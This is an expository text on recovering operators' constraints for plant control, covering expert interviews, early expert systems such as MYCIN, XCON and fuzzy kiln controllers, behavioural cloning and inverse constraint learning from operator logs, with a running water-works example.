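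These studies are very small, and two of the three scored only three people each. They agree well enough to support the rough conclusion that good experts who try to be thorough leave out about half of what they could say. The geology students in the Nottingham experiments left out even more. The evidence is too imprecise for an engineer to estimate how many constraints are missing for a particular plant.

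### What another expert adds

If one expert leaves out a third of the list even after questioning, the obvious remedy is to interview more experts. Sullivan and colleagues cite estimates of two to five from research in other fields, but add that nobody had established the number needed for surgery.

Riggle, Wadman and colleagues (2013), in *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development*, looked for a way to include more experts with little extra effort. They studied how doctors insert a central venous catheter, a tube that goes into a large vein. One physician performed the procedure on a mannequin and then reviewed the film with an interviewer, who asked about each action, the information that led to it, its possible results and what each result would mean. The researchers combined the answers with published checklists and sent a questionnaire to 52 other physicians,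 of whom 13 returned usable answers. Three more physicians checked the outcome by performing the procedure.

The finished list had 29 steps, at least six more than any published list, and 39 decision points. The 13 questionnaires added no new steps but supplied most of the decision points. The final check produced only minor changes, such as moving one step to make the patient more comfortable.

This suggests that one careful interview, together with the existing literature, can recover most of what people do, while further experts mainly add what to watch for and what can go wrong. The questionnaire's design probably exaggerates this contrast. It asked about the information and possible outcomes for every listed step, but left only blank sections at the end for missing steps. Busy physicians are more likely to answer a specific question than to fill in a blank section.

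If the pattern holds in plants, an engineer should hesitate to stop after the first good interview. The first operator may describe the whole restart of a filter correctly, but only the third or fourth may remember that it goes wrong after heavy frost. Plants also have fewer experts to interview than hospitals do. Thousands of physicians can insert a central line, but perhaps six people have ever run filter 4, and two of them may have retired. The engineer cannot recruit more experts, and may do better to ask those six about more incidents.

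Larger studies are possible where many sites do the same work. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues describe interviews with 102 anaesthesiologists who had worked through realistic simulated emergencies. Much of a grid controller's work follows the same physics everywhere, so a similar study could use a simulated network fault, though it would reveal little about the quirks of any one substation.

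### From the operating theatre to the control room

Surgery resembles only part of an operator's job. Riggle and colleagues distinguish linear procedures, in which a person usually repeats a step that gives a poor result, from branching tasks, in which each result may lead to different actions and further decisions. Starting up a pump or washing a filter is mostly linear, so the surgical figures may be a fair guide to what operators would leave out. Dealing with a blocked intake is a branching task with no fixed list of steps, so researchers would have to decide which branches were worth including before they could calculate the percentage an operator had omitted.

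Operators might omit more than surgeons in such tasks, because they have more to mention and much of it comes up rarely. But the gas controllers Umbers recorded talked readily about their forecasts, and control-room records can prompt an operator's memory. The surgical studies don't show which effect is larger.

The items that the interviews did recover present another difficulty. One decision point on the colonoscopy list is to determine "how much you can push without causing harm". This is a limit, and a dangerous one to exceed, but the list gives no value for it. The central-line list likewise includes considering how far to advance the wire. Trainees can use such items because they will learn the amount by practising under supervision, but a control engineer could not program either one as it stands.

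Interviewers who want constraints therefore have to go further than those who want teaching material. When the operator says that she brings the flow back gently, they can vary the rate in a series of "what if" questions until she objects, then do the same for the length of the low-flow spell and the reservoir level. They should end each series by asking whether she has seen the consequences herself. If she hasn't, the engineer should label her figure a guess, and may be able to replace it after a cautious trial.

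Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their study took about 30 hours, and they cite 30 to 35 hours of work for every hour of expertise that a trained analyst captures. At that rate, ten two-hour interviews would take at least 600 hours, or about four months for one person working full time. The experts may need to give far less time. The catheter study scheduled only four hours of physicians' time, apart from the questionnaires. A utility whose most experienced operator retires in the spring would do well to record the interviews first and leave most of the analysis until later, although the analyst will then find questions that only the retired operator could have answered.

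## Case histories of expert systems: why they struggled

In the 1970s and 1980s, builders of expert systems turned experts' statements into rules and let a program reason with them. The program's mistakes revealed what the experts had left out, which nobody can tell from an interview transcript alone. Most of the commercial systems soon fell out of use, for reasons that are still debated. One that did well controlled cement kilns, using rules that came from kiln operators.

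### Rules, and the trouble of getting them

A rule-based expert system stores its knowledge as IF–THEN rules. A separate program, the inference engine, determines which rules apply to each case. An engineer can therefore add a rule without changing the rest of the system.

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis. One of its rules was that an organism is probably a Bacteroides if it is a gram-negative, rod-shaped bacterium, grows without oxygen, came from the patient's blood and probably entered through the gut. MYCIN worked backwards from conclusions. To decide whether the patient had Bacteroides, it looked for rules with that conclusion and tried to establish each of their conditions by using other rules or asking the doctor.

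Each rule also had a certainty, 0.9 in this case. If certainties were ordinary probabilities, 0.9 would mean the evidence closes nine-tenths of the gap between the doctor's earlier belief and complete certainty, so a belief of 20 per cent would rise to 92 per cent. But MYCIN's developers admit in *Major Lessons from This Work* that the number reflected both the strength of the evidence and the danger of ignoring the organism. They would have preferred a separate number for each, but the specialists were unwilling or unable to be so precise. Although the scale was continuous, the specialists needed no more than four or five degrees of certainty. An engineer who asks operators how heavily to penalise each breach of a soft constraint should probably expect equally coarse answers.

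Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, held that a program's competence comes mainly from what it knows, and much less from how cleverly it reasons. If so, a project can go no faster than people can get knowledge out of an expert and into the program, a limit known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) lists acquiring, representing and using knowledge among the important technical problems of building such programs.

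Part of the bottleneck was the work of entering knowledge into the program. In an early version of DENDRAL, a Stanford program that identified molecules, the atomic weight of carbon was written into the code, and someone had to rewrite that code whenever a new element came up. The Stanford researchers moved such facts into tables and gave MYCIN a rule editor that accepted something close to English. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter by MYCIN's developers, reports that separating the medical knowledge from the program made the knowledge easier to acquire, but not by as much as they had hoped.

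The slow part was repeatedly adding and testing rules. The expert proposed a rule, and the knowledge engineer entered it and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken. They discussed any problems. Once the old cases worked, the expert tried new ones until something went wrong, and then the process began again. The developers had also assumed that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others, but some experts wanted to see similar rules first, and sometimes they had to understand how the program would combine the rules.

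### MYCIN and XCON

MYCIN ended up with about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts. Its developers tested it by asking outside specialists to rate the treatments that MYCIN, Stanford's own specialists, junior doctors and students recommended for the same difficult cases. The outside specialists disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with the Stanford specialists. The knowledge that the experts had put into words was enough for this narrow task, even if it was incomplete.

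Yet no hospital ward ever used MYCIN, and its developers stopped work on its knowledge of infections in 1978. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about results already stored on other computers in the same building. Wards did not have the kind of computer MYCIN needed. The doctors at the university hospital, whom the developers met every day, may not have needed help with antibiotics and did not want it. The developers later said they had been naive to believe that a real need and a good program would be enough.

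XCON did reach daily use, so its history shows how much work it takes to maintain an expert system. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the components of its VAX computers, so most orders were unique. Someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where every part would go. After earlier attempts to automate this work failed, DEC turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote a rule-based program called R1, later renamed XCON. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes the program's first two years, and *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) give later figures.

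| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Demonstration on simple orders, after three person-months |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Ready for formal testing |
| June 1980 | about 500 | After a rewrite |
| December 1980 | about 850 | In use at DEC's American assembly plants |
| Reported in 1986 | about 3,500 | After more than 50 person-years of further work |
| Reported in 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

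(The last two figures are so far apart that they probably describe different dates or count the rules differently.)

McDermott built the demonstration from two manuals and conversations with one engineer. It could configure simple systems, and he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. It had only a third, because the special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task.

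McDermott found the missing rules by showing experts the program's output. When they spotted a mistake, they explained what should have happened and usually thought of several related points, each of which became another rule. He came to believe that this was the only way to get the knowledge from them. The experts had sworn that they had told him everything about two parts of the job, but they were wrong.

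Tests on ordinary cases did not reveal how much was still missing. In late 1979, six experts checked the program's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. They were impressed. But between May and December 1980, staff at the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. Errors in the rules and gaps in the rules each accounted for about a fifth of these reports, which works out at roughly one order in six. (Another fifth came from people who had misunderstood a correct result.)

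XCON eventually configured more than 97 per cent of VAX orders, according to Bobrow and colleagues. They report that some 35 per cent of the later additions to its rules dealt with new types of computer, 15 per cent dealt with new duties such as planning the floor layout, and almost half refined what the program could already do. By 1987, DEC had to change some 60 rules a week. Soloway and colleagues report that XCON still performed well but was becoming harder to change, and that DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language.

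### Kiln operators' rules

A cement kiln is a long, slowly turning tube with a flame at one end. Ground limestone and clay enter at the back end and become clinker, hard lumps that are later ground into cement. UNIDO's *Kiln Control* (1980), a seminar paper by an engineer at the Danish company F. L. Smidth, explains why computer control of kilns had progressed so little. Instruments work poorly in the heat and dust, and nobody can measure conditions in the burning zone directly or infer them from the quality of the clinker until after a long delay. The equations for the heat inside the kiln are also very complex.

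Operators managed anyway. They watched whether the clinker slid jerkily in a solid cake or turned over steadily, and followed the load on the motor that turns the kiln. Some of what they knew was already in print. *The Rotary Cement Kiln* (1972), a textbook by Kurt Peray and Joseph Waddell, has a table that tells operators what to do for different combinations of burning-zone temperature, oxygen in the exhaust gas and back-end temperature. Jantzen (1998), in *Fuzzy Supervisory Control*, reproduces five of its cases:

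| Case | Burning zone | Oxygen | Back end | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | OK | Low | Low | Speed up the fan, then add fuel |
| 11 | OK | Low | OK | Cut the fuel slightly |
| 12 | OK | Low | High | Cut the fuel, then slow the fan |
| 13 | OK | OK | Low | Speed up the fan and add fuel |
| 14 | OK | OK | OK | None |

Peray and Waddell also give a reason for each action. In case 10, for example, the operator adjusts the fan first, partly because the extra fuel will need more oxygen. This implies a constraint that no fuel should be added while oxygen is low. The constraint fits all three cases with low oxygen, and it would still be useful if a learned controller replaced the rest of the table.

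For case 14, the textbook advises the operator to do nothing, but adds, "do not get overconfident". A program can easily do nothing and keep reading its instruments indefinitely, which covers part of the warning. But a good operator also watches for trouble that the three readings don't reveal, such as clinker that has started to slide in a cake, and a rule about those readings can't encode that.

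### From "low" to litres of fuel

A computer can use the table only if "low" and "OK" are defined. Fuzzy logic can define them by allowing a statement to be partly true. In 1974 Ebrahim Mamdani and his student Sedrak Assilian used rules with such graded terms to control a small steam engine. According to Jantzen, F. L. Smidth combined Mamdani's method with the operators' rules of thumb.

The method gives each word a membership function, which turns a reading into a number from 0 to 1. Suppose that oxygen is fully "low" at 1 per cent or less, and not low at all at 2 per cent or more. In between, the degree is

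LOW(x) = 2 − x

where x is the oxygen percentage. A reading of 1.4 per cent is then low to degree 0.6. Suppose also that the burning-zone temperature is OK to degree 0.8 and the back-end temperature to degree 0.75. Case 11 needs all three conditions, so it applies only as far as the weakest of them:

min(0.8, 0.6, 0.75) = 0.6

If "cut the fuel slightly" means 100 litres an hour, this rule contributes a cut of 60. With a sharp boundary at 1.5 per cent oxygen, the controller would cut the full 100 litres an hour at 1.49 per cent and nothing at 1.51. With the graded version, it cuts 51 litres an hour at 1.49 per cent and 49 at 1.51.

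The UNIDO paper shows the whole calculation for a simplified controller with two inputs. One is free lime, meaning lime that has not combined with the other ingredients, which is high when the clinker is underburnt. The other is the trend in the kiln's torque, the turning force that its motor has to supply, which tends to rise as the burning zone gets hotter. Together they give nine situations, each with a change in fuel in litres an hour:

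| Free lime | Torque rising | Torque steady | Torque falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | +150 | +300 |
| OK | −150 | 0 | +150 |
| Low | −300 | −150 | 0 |

In the paper's example, free lime is high to degree 0.85 and OK to degree 0.07, while torque is steady to degree 0.75 and falling to degree 0.08. The "high and steady" rule therefore applies to degree 0.75 and contributes 113 litres an hour. The "high and falling" rule contributes 24, and the "OK and falling" rule contributes 11. The controller adds these up and increases the fuel by 148 litres an hour.

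The same paper mentions exceptions that the nine situations leave out. A fast drop in torque can mean that the material in the burning zone has melted, and following the simplified table could then mean adding fuel to a kiln that is already too hot. When the coating on the kiln's inner wall breaks away, operators have to ignore the torque until a new coating has settled. An engineer could write either exception as a constraint on when the controller may act on the torque reading.

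By 1980, fuzzy logic had been controlling a few kilns experimentally for some time. The F. L. Smidth engineer wrote that the computer was "certainly not any better" than an experienced operator, but could take over much of the dull routine. This claim is unusually modest for a company developing a product, which makes it more believable. F. L. Smidth later produced a second-generation controller, Fuzzy II.

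### Ranking goals that conflict

A kiln operator wants stable running, good clinker, high output, complete combustion and low fuel use, and usually can't have them all at once. Fuzzy II has a separate set of rules for each goal and a scheme for ranking the goals. For each goal i, the controller calculates a deviation eᵢ between −1 and 1, where 0 means that the kiln fully meets the goal. The goal's weight is

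wᵢ = 1 − |eᵢ|

and the controller multiplies each action by the weights of all the goals ranked above it. Suppose that stability has a deviation of 0.2 and clinker quality one of −0.5. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.5, so an action to save fuel, which ranks below both, goes ahead at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of its normal strength. If the kiln missed either of the higher goals completely, the fuel-saving rules would have no effect at all.

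With this scheme, operators only have to rank the goals and say how large a deviation counts as complete failure, which they would find easier than saying how many tons of clinker a litre of fuel is worth. But the scheme only softens conflicts between goals. In the example, the controller still saves fuel at 40 per cent strength when quality is halfway to complete failure. A limit that must never be broken needs separate treatment, and Fuzzy II checks the process constraints later, when it converts the result into an actual change.

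Kiln control avoided most of the difficulties of MYCIN and XCON. Peray and Waddell had already written down the operators' rules to train people, so the bottleneck was much less of a problem. Bobrow and colleagues advise using expert systems for fairly routine work rather than exotic and rare problems, and most of a kiln operator's adjustments are routine. Operators could also switch back to manual control when they thought they would do better, so the rules did not have to cover everything. A plant where nobody has written down the operators' rules may not get similar results.

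### What became of the early systems

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up by telephone on a group of commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. Between 1987 and 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. The overall market was about a tenth of the $4 billion forecasters had expected.

Gill concludes that the most important causes of the systems' short lives seemed to be managerial. Users did not accept the systems, developers left, companies had trouble moving from development to maintenance, and their priorities changed. The systems had generally not failed on technical performance or cost.

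This is the best evidence available on what happened to working systems, but it is weak evidence on whether experts can explain what they know. A project that failed because its expert could not state the rules would probably never have appeared in a catalogue of applications, and there may have been many such projects. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, call theirs one of very few rule-based expert systems to have gone into operation.

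### Four explanations

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that expert systems were based on a mistaken view of expertise. In their account, beginners follow rules, but experts recognise a situation as similar to earlier ones and see at once what to do. An expert asked for rules falls back on those learned as a beginner, so a program built on them will be competent at best. They describe flight instructors who taught trainees to scan the instruments in a fixed order, although a study of the instructors' eye movements found that they didn't follow it themselves.

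Independent specialists rated MYCIN's advice as highly as that of experts, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of this argument. Feigenbaum (1993) maintained in *Tiger in a Cage* that expert systems often perform at a world-class level in narrow areas. McDermott's experience supports a weaker version, in which experts cannot list their knowledge on request but can supply much of it when they see a program go wrong. It probably also matters that infections come with written test results and computer orders with parts lists. A kiln operator watching the clinker move is closer to the expert the Dreyfus brothers had in mind, and F. L. Smidth did not claim to have surpassed that operator.

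Other researchers blamed poor methods. The European developers of KADS, a method for designing knowledge-based systems, objected to the idea that knowledge sits in an expert's head, ready to be extracted as rules. They wanted engineers to model the task first and to keep facts about the subject separate from the strategy for using them. MYCIN's rules, for example, didn't distinguish between definitions, causes, statistical patterns and rules of thumb. Its developers found that the rules gave good advice but were unsuitable for teaching, because students couldn't see how they fitted together. McDermott's rewrite of R1 removed a third of its rules while adding some abilities, which also suggests that better organisation would have helped. But Shadbolt's group found that knowledge engineers captured less from transcripts when they had a model to guide them, and XCON was profitable for years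 despite its untidy rules.

XCON better fits a third explanation, that rules decay. New products and newly discovered exceptions kept making its rules wrong or incomplete. Bobrow and colleagues give a more abrupt example from Xerox, where researchers spent three months on a prototype for diagnosing faults in a computer disk system. After a three-month break, they found that the company had replaced the disk with a simpler one, which made the prototype useless.

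Paul Compton and his colleagues in Australia developed ripple-down rules to make expert systems easier to maintain. They had noticed that experts rarely explain how they reach a conclusion, but justify it against whatever alternative someone has just proposed. In their method, an expert who sees a wrong conclusion adds an exception to the rule that produced it. The program stores the case that prompted each rule, and the expert names a feature that distinguishes the new case from the stored one.

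Suppose the rule is to keep filter 4 at or below 80 per cent, and the program flags a violation when the operator at the water works exceeds that limit during a large fire. She adds the exception "unless there is a fire". Months later the program allows full flow during a fire drill, and she adds an exception to the exception. She never has to look at the other rules, because her change can't affect them. A hospital pathologist in Sydney built a system of about 2,000 rules for interpreting laboratory results this way while the system was in routine use. This is impressive, but a pathologist can read a laboratory report before it goes out, so a wrong conclusion does little harm.

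Gill's survey and the history of MYCIN both support the fourth explanation, that organisations were at fault. A smaller incident at DEC shows that such causes can be hard to separate from gaps in knowledge. About a fifth of the orders at one plant were incomplete, and R1 added the missing parts, as its developers had intended. In July 1980, McDermott learned that this made its output useless for those orders, because the plant assembled whatever it could and asked the customer about the rest. R1 lacked a fact that everyone at the plant knew, but someone surveying the plant might have recorded the problem as poor acceptance by users.

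The last two explanations have the strongest evidence for systems that reached regular use. For projects that never did, the main obstacle may well have been that experts couldn't state their rules, but nobody seems to have counted such projects.

### What a list of constraints would inherit

A list of constraints avoids part of the Dreyfus brothers' objection. An operator who can't explain how she chooses a pump speed may still recognise an unacceptable one, and the brothers say experts are good at recognition. Jantzen describes a design procedure by Hassan Yazdi that separates such conditions from the rest of the control strategy. On an experimental distillation column in Denmark, one condition is that a pump must not run at high load with almost no flow, because vapour bubbles form. The condition holds whether a person, a fuzzy rule or a learned controller sets the pump's speed, and writing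 it requires no theory of how best to cool the column.

Omissions would still be a problem, and possibly a worse one. Surgeons left out about a third of the items on a checklist even after structured questioning, and two-thirds of R1's early rules dealt with special situations. When a gap in R1's rules produced a faulty diagram, an expert could correct it before anyone built the computer, but a learned controller with a gap in its constraints may do the damage before anyone sees the mistake. It may also reach states that no operator has seen. Stefik and Conway (1982) point out in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge* that the usual approach assumes that the knowledge exists and that some expert can articulate it. That knowledge does not exist for states outside everyone's experience.

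Wrong entries would also do more harm. MYCIN's developers dealt with doubtful rules by including several overlapping ones, so that the correct ones would usually outweigh a mistake. But a single unfounded hard constraint binds the controller however many sound ones surround it, and even two sound ones can conflict. If two other filters fail, for example, the limit on filter 4 and the reservoir's minimum level may leave the controller with no permitted action. A possible remedy, based on the kiln's ranking of goals, is to ask the operators in advance which limit should give way.

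The structure of knowledge, which KADS focused on, matters less for a list of fifty limits than for XCON's thousands of rules. The limits are also likely to go out of date more slowly, because a water works doesn't bring out new models every year. But they will go out of date, sometimes without anyone noticing. If new sand makes filter 4 safe at 90 per cent, the old limit of 80 wastes capacity. An operator may notice the controller blocking a sensible action and add an exception, much as with ripple-down rules. But if ageing sand lowers the true limit to 75 per cent, nothing looks wrong until the water turns cloudy.

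The organisational causes would apply just as much to a list of constraints. Someone has to be responsible for the list after its authors have left, and operators have to believe that it protects the plant rather than threatening their jobs. MYCIN's developers put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent, and stored the author, date and justification of each rule. A utility could do the same with little effort, and would then at least know why filter 4 has a limit of 80 per cent and whom to ask before raising it.

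## Logs of operators' actions: copying behaviour and inferring constraints

Interviews, card sorts and expert systems all need operators to put what they know into words. Control-room computers also store the plant's readings and the operators' commands, which show what operators do without their having to explain it. Researchers have used such records to copy what a skilled person does and to infer what that person is avoiding. Only the second use produces constraints directly, but the attempts at copying came first and exposed many of the difficulties.

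### Learning from examples

In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), Donald Michie, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, proposed a way round the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. He pointed out that experts train apprentices mainly by presenting a carefully ordered series of examples, not by stating rules. He called the skill "know-how", the expert's account of it "say-how" and the demonstration "show-how". If a program could learn from show-how, nobody would have to state the rules. Tests in his laboratory had convinced him that as a skill gets more complex, experts become unable to explain it surprisingly soon.

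The programs Michie had in mind build decision trees. A decision tree is a series of tests on a case's measurements, in which each result determines either the next test or the conclusion. In his best example, researchers in Illinois gave a program descriptions of 307 diseased soybean plants, each with 35 characteristics and a confirmed diagnosis. They also interviewed a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, and wrote down his rules. On 376 new plants, Jacobsen's rules were right 83 per cent of the time and the program's rules more than 99 per cent. Jacobsen improved his rules to 93 per cent, then adopted the program's rules as his reference.

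This result is impressive, but a control-room log is harder to learn from. The program was given the correct diagnosis for every plant, while a log records only what the operator did, not which actions were necessary, which were harmless habits and which were mistakes.

Michie still wanted to consult experts for part of the work. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, he describes a chess master who could list the half-dozen or so features that mattered in a position but couldn't explain how he combined them. A program worked out the combination from cases the master had judged. The work might be divided between operators and a program in the same way, since operators who thought aloud in control rooms readily named the readings they used but seldom gave their rules for using them.

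### Copying pole balancers, pilots and crane drivers

Training a program on recordings of someone controlling a machine is called behavioural cloning, another of Michie's terms. The engineer records the machine's state and the person's action at each moment, then trains the program to produce the same action in the same state.

A student project shows the appeal of learning from operators' actions. Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* describes eight students who learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They saw only four readings, shown as moving bars, and didn't know what they were controlling. Two students who had succeeded at least once then spent about a week trying to write a program that would do the same. They wrote numerous versions, each around 30 lines long, but none could complete the task. A single line that chose the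 direction of each push from the sign of a weighted sum of the four readings would have been enough. The students reported that some of their decisions were reflexes. They had also relied on how long a reading had been moving in one direction, which the program could not use because it received only current values.

One of the students, Andrej Zalar, later gave a learning program two recordings of his own performance and obtained several working controllers. The comparison is a little unfair to the handwritten programs, because by then he knew what the system was, could watch it on an animated display and had performed with special care. The controller that Bratko examined reversed its push about five times as often as Zalar did. A controller learned from an operator's recordings can match the operator's results without following the same method, so an engineer can't safely infer the operator's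 constraints from it.

*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an experiment in which three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times from take-off to landing, which produced about 90,000 records. The researchers divided the flight into seven stages and built a decision tree for each of four controls in each stage, or 28 trees per pilot. One take-off tree leaves the stick level if the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon. Otherwise, the tree pulls the stick back hard once the aircraft is moving.

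The researchers couldn't tell from the records which readings to pair with each action or whose style to copy. A pilot reacts at least a second after whatever prompts an action, or acts in anticipation, and the log doesn't identify the prompt, so the researchers paired each action with the readings from a fixed time earlier. In a water works the gap could be hours, for example if the operator raises the coagulant dose at noon because of rain she saw at breakfast. A pilot can hold altitude with the throttle or with the elevators, and a mixture of the two might not work, so the researchers cloned each pilot separately.

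The clones flew very smoothly. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, calls this the clean-up effect. People's records contain lapses of attention and the corrections that follow. Researchers prune a decision tree by cutting off branches that rest on few examples or do little for its accuracy, and this removes most of the lapses. Clones of people operating a simulated container crane outperformed the people they copied. At a telephone factory, a clone of the person who assigned workers to the production line did at least as well as that person in 25 simulated shifts.

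*Imitation Learning from Operator Experiences for a Real time CNC Machine Controller* (2023) reports a similar effect in records from a real computer-controlled metal cutter that made the same part repeatedly for a month. Its operators adjusted the feed rate, the speed at which the tool advances through the metal. The best models learned useful patterns in these adjustments and removed what the researchers considered noise.

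Pruning is risky when looking for constraints because it could delete a rare exception, such as the one night when the operator at the water works ran filter 4 hard during a fire. Dropping one-off phrases from a think-aloud transcript carries the same risk.

### Outside the recorded conditions

Clones often fail when the starting conditions change or something disturbs the machine. Making them is also unreliable. Šuc and Bratko (1999) say in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints* that typically well below half of the clones succeed.

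Clones fail partly because skilled people rarely get into trouble. A pilot in calm air has nothing to do after reaching the right height and heading, so the recording contains few examples of recovery. When the clone makes a small error, it enters a state the pilot never entered and has no example to copy. Good controllers of the sugar factory had seen little of its table for the same reason. In 1994 Arentz added random turbulence to the flight simulator while people were flying, and the resulting clones coped much better with changed conditions. An engineer can't disturb a water works to collect better data, but can add disturbances in a simulator or search the archives for start-ups, storms and breakdowns.

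A second cause is that a simple clone maps states to actions without representing the goal, so it can't choose another way to reach it. Stirling (1995) dealt with this by asking experts to rate, from 0 to 1, how directly each control affected each goal. A program then worked out which controls to use for every combination of small and large errors, including cases where a control had failed. Bain and Sammut report that the method successfully controlled a simulated steel rolling mill. The experts didn't have to explain their strategy, and the program could handle failures that might never appear in a log.

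### Learning the relationships an operator maintains

Šuc and Bratko separated the operator's aim from the actions that achieved it. Their crane had to carry a load from position 0 to position 60 and lower it without leaving it swinging. The load hangs by a rope from a trolley and swings behind it, so a beginner has to keep slowing down and waiting. Experienced operators use the trolley's movement to cancel the swing.

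The researchers took a recording of the fastest operator and looked for an equation connecting the trolley's speed to the other measurements. The most significant one was

v = 0.902 + 0.090x − 0.0018x² + 0.050φ

where v is the desired speed, x the trolley's position and φ the angle of the rope. A separate model, also learned from recordings, predicted how the crane would respond to different forces. At each step, the controller chose the forces that would bring the crane closest to the desired speed and rope length. It finished faster than the operator had.

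The equation is easier to understand as a curve. With the rope vertical, the desired speed rises from 0.90 at the start to about 2.03 at position 25, then falls to nearly zero at position 60. The last term makes the trolley speed up as the rope angle increases and slow down as it decreases, which damps the swing. Šuc and Bratko therefore reduced the equation to three qualitative constraints:

- The desired speed increases with the rope angle.
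- In the first part of the journey, the desired speed increases with position.
- In the rest of the journey, the desired speed decreases with position.

To test whether these captured what mattered, they replaced the equation with randomly generated curves that rose and fell in the same places. They found that the exact curve mattered less than its overall shape. A controller could adjust the numbers to do better than the operator. Šuc and Bratko (2000), in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, report that learning the trajectory and the machine's response separately usually works better than cloning actions directly.

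An operator can also read the three statements and disagree with them, which is hardly possible with 28 decision trees. Her agreement doesn't prove the statements correct, though, because people's descriptions of their performance may conflict with the recordings of it (Urbančič, 2001, *Learning and understanding human skill*).

Unlike the limit on filter 4, these constraints describe what one operator did, not what every operator must avoid. An operator who crosses the yard more slowly and never lets the load swing breaks no safety rule, but turning the fast operator's relationships into hard constraints would forbid that strategy. Those relationships are better used as soft constraints or as a starting point for training.

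### Inferring what the operator avoided

Constraints can be inferred from what is missing from the records. If an operator could have earned a higher reward by entering some state but never did, perhaps something forbade it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) uses this idea to rank possible constraints.

Their method starts with a reward and a model of what the system can do. A run is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as a night's pumping. The method assumes that people tend to choose runs with high rewards but are otherwise as random as possible. If C is the set of constraints, the probability of a run is

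P(run) = exp(R(run)) ÷ Z(C)  if C permits the run, and 0 if it does not

where R(run) is the total reward and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the runs that C permits. Forbidding some runs makes Z smaller, which makes every remaining run more probable.

Suppose the operator at the water works has three ways to meet demand on a dry evening. Running filter 4 flat out is cheapest and has a reward of 2. Spreading the flow over all the filters has a reward of 1, and buying water from a neighbouring utility has a reward of 0. The values of exp(R) are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. If nothing were forbidden, we would expect her to run filter 4 flat out on 67 per cent of such evenings (7.39 ÷ 11.11).

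In ten evenings of records, she never takes that option. If the method forbids it, Z falls from 11.11 to 3.72, and what she did each evening becomes 11.11 ÷ 3.72, or 2.99, times as probable. Over ten evenings, the records become about 57,000 times as probable. This is strong evidence for the constraint, provided the rewards are right.

The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any run in the records. Scobee and Sastry's program adds that constraint, recalculates, adds the next best, and stops when another constraint would barely improve the fit. The stopping rule is essential because the constraint that best fits the records forbids everything the operator didn't do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another safeguard, a penalty that grows with the size of the constraint set.

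Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a room around an obstacle. They first estimated the walkers' reward from recordings made without the obstacle, then looked for constraints in the new recordings. The program found the obstacle but missed some of the squares the obstacle covered, and marked three free squares as forbidden. A plant's archives might allow a similar comparison between the months before and after a new pump was installed.

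Later researchers extended the idea to machines with too many states to list. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a version with two steps. The first trains a policy to earn as much reward as the current constraint allows. The second adjusts the constraint to separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visited. The steps repeat until the policy behaves like the expert.

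### How many runs are enough

An operator may miss a state by chance. If a fraction p of unconstrained runs would enter it, the probability that N independent runs all avoid it by luck is (1 − p)ᴺ. The last column of the table gives the number of runs needed to bring this probability below 5 per cent:

| Unconstrained runs that would enter the state | Chance that 20 runs all miss it | Runs needed |
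|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0008 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 2,995 |

Twenty runs that avoid a state are plenty of evidence for a constraint if the reward makes that state very attractive, but almost none if only one run in a hundred would enter it without a constraint, since operators would then usually miss it anyway. If each run is a day, ruling out luck takes about ten months for a state with those one-in-a-hundred odds, and more than eight years for a state ten times rarer. In practice it takes longer, because neighbouring days share the same weather and the same few operators and so aren't independent.

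Rare states can matter even if a controller with the same reward would seldom enter them. A chance of one per cent a day means three or four visits a year, which is too many if a visit wrecks a pump. A controller may also enter such states more often than this calculation suggests, especially if it is still learning by trial and error.

Testing many possible constraints causes the opposite error, inferring constraints that don't exist. If a thousand harmless states each appear in 30 per cent of runs, on average 0.8 of them will be absent from 20 runs by chance, and the program might forbid one of these. In Scobee and Sastry's simulations, a loose stopping rule with fewer than ten demonstrations fitted the records closely but produced many false constraints. Even with 100 demonstrations, the program missed a real constraint on moving diagonally backwards, because nobody heading for the goal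 would have made that move anyway.

### Forbidden, costly or merely unfamiliar

More data would not remove the other difficulties. Suppose three years of logs show that filter 4 never ran above 80 per cent. The logs would be the same whether a higher flow would damage the filter, would only cloud the water, or had not been tried since an old manager advised against it. In the first case the limit should be hard, but in the second, cloudy water would be acceptable in an emergency.

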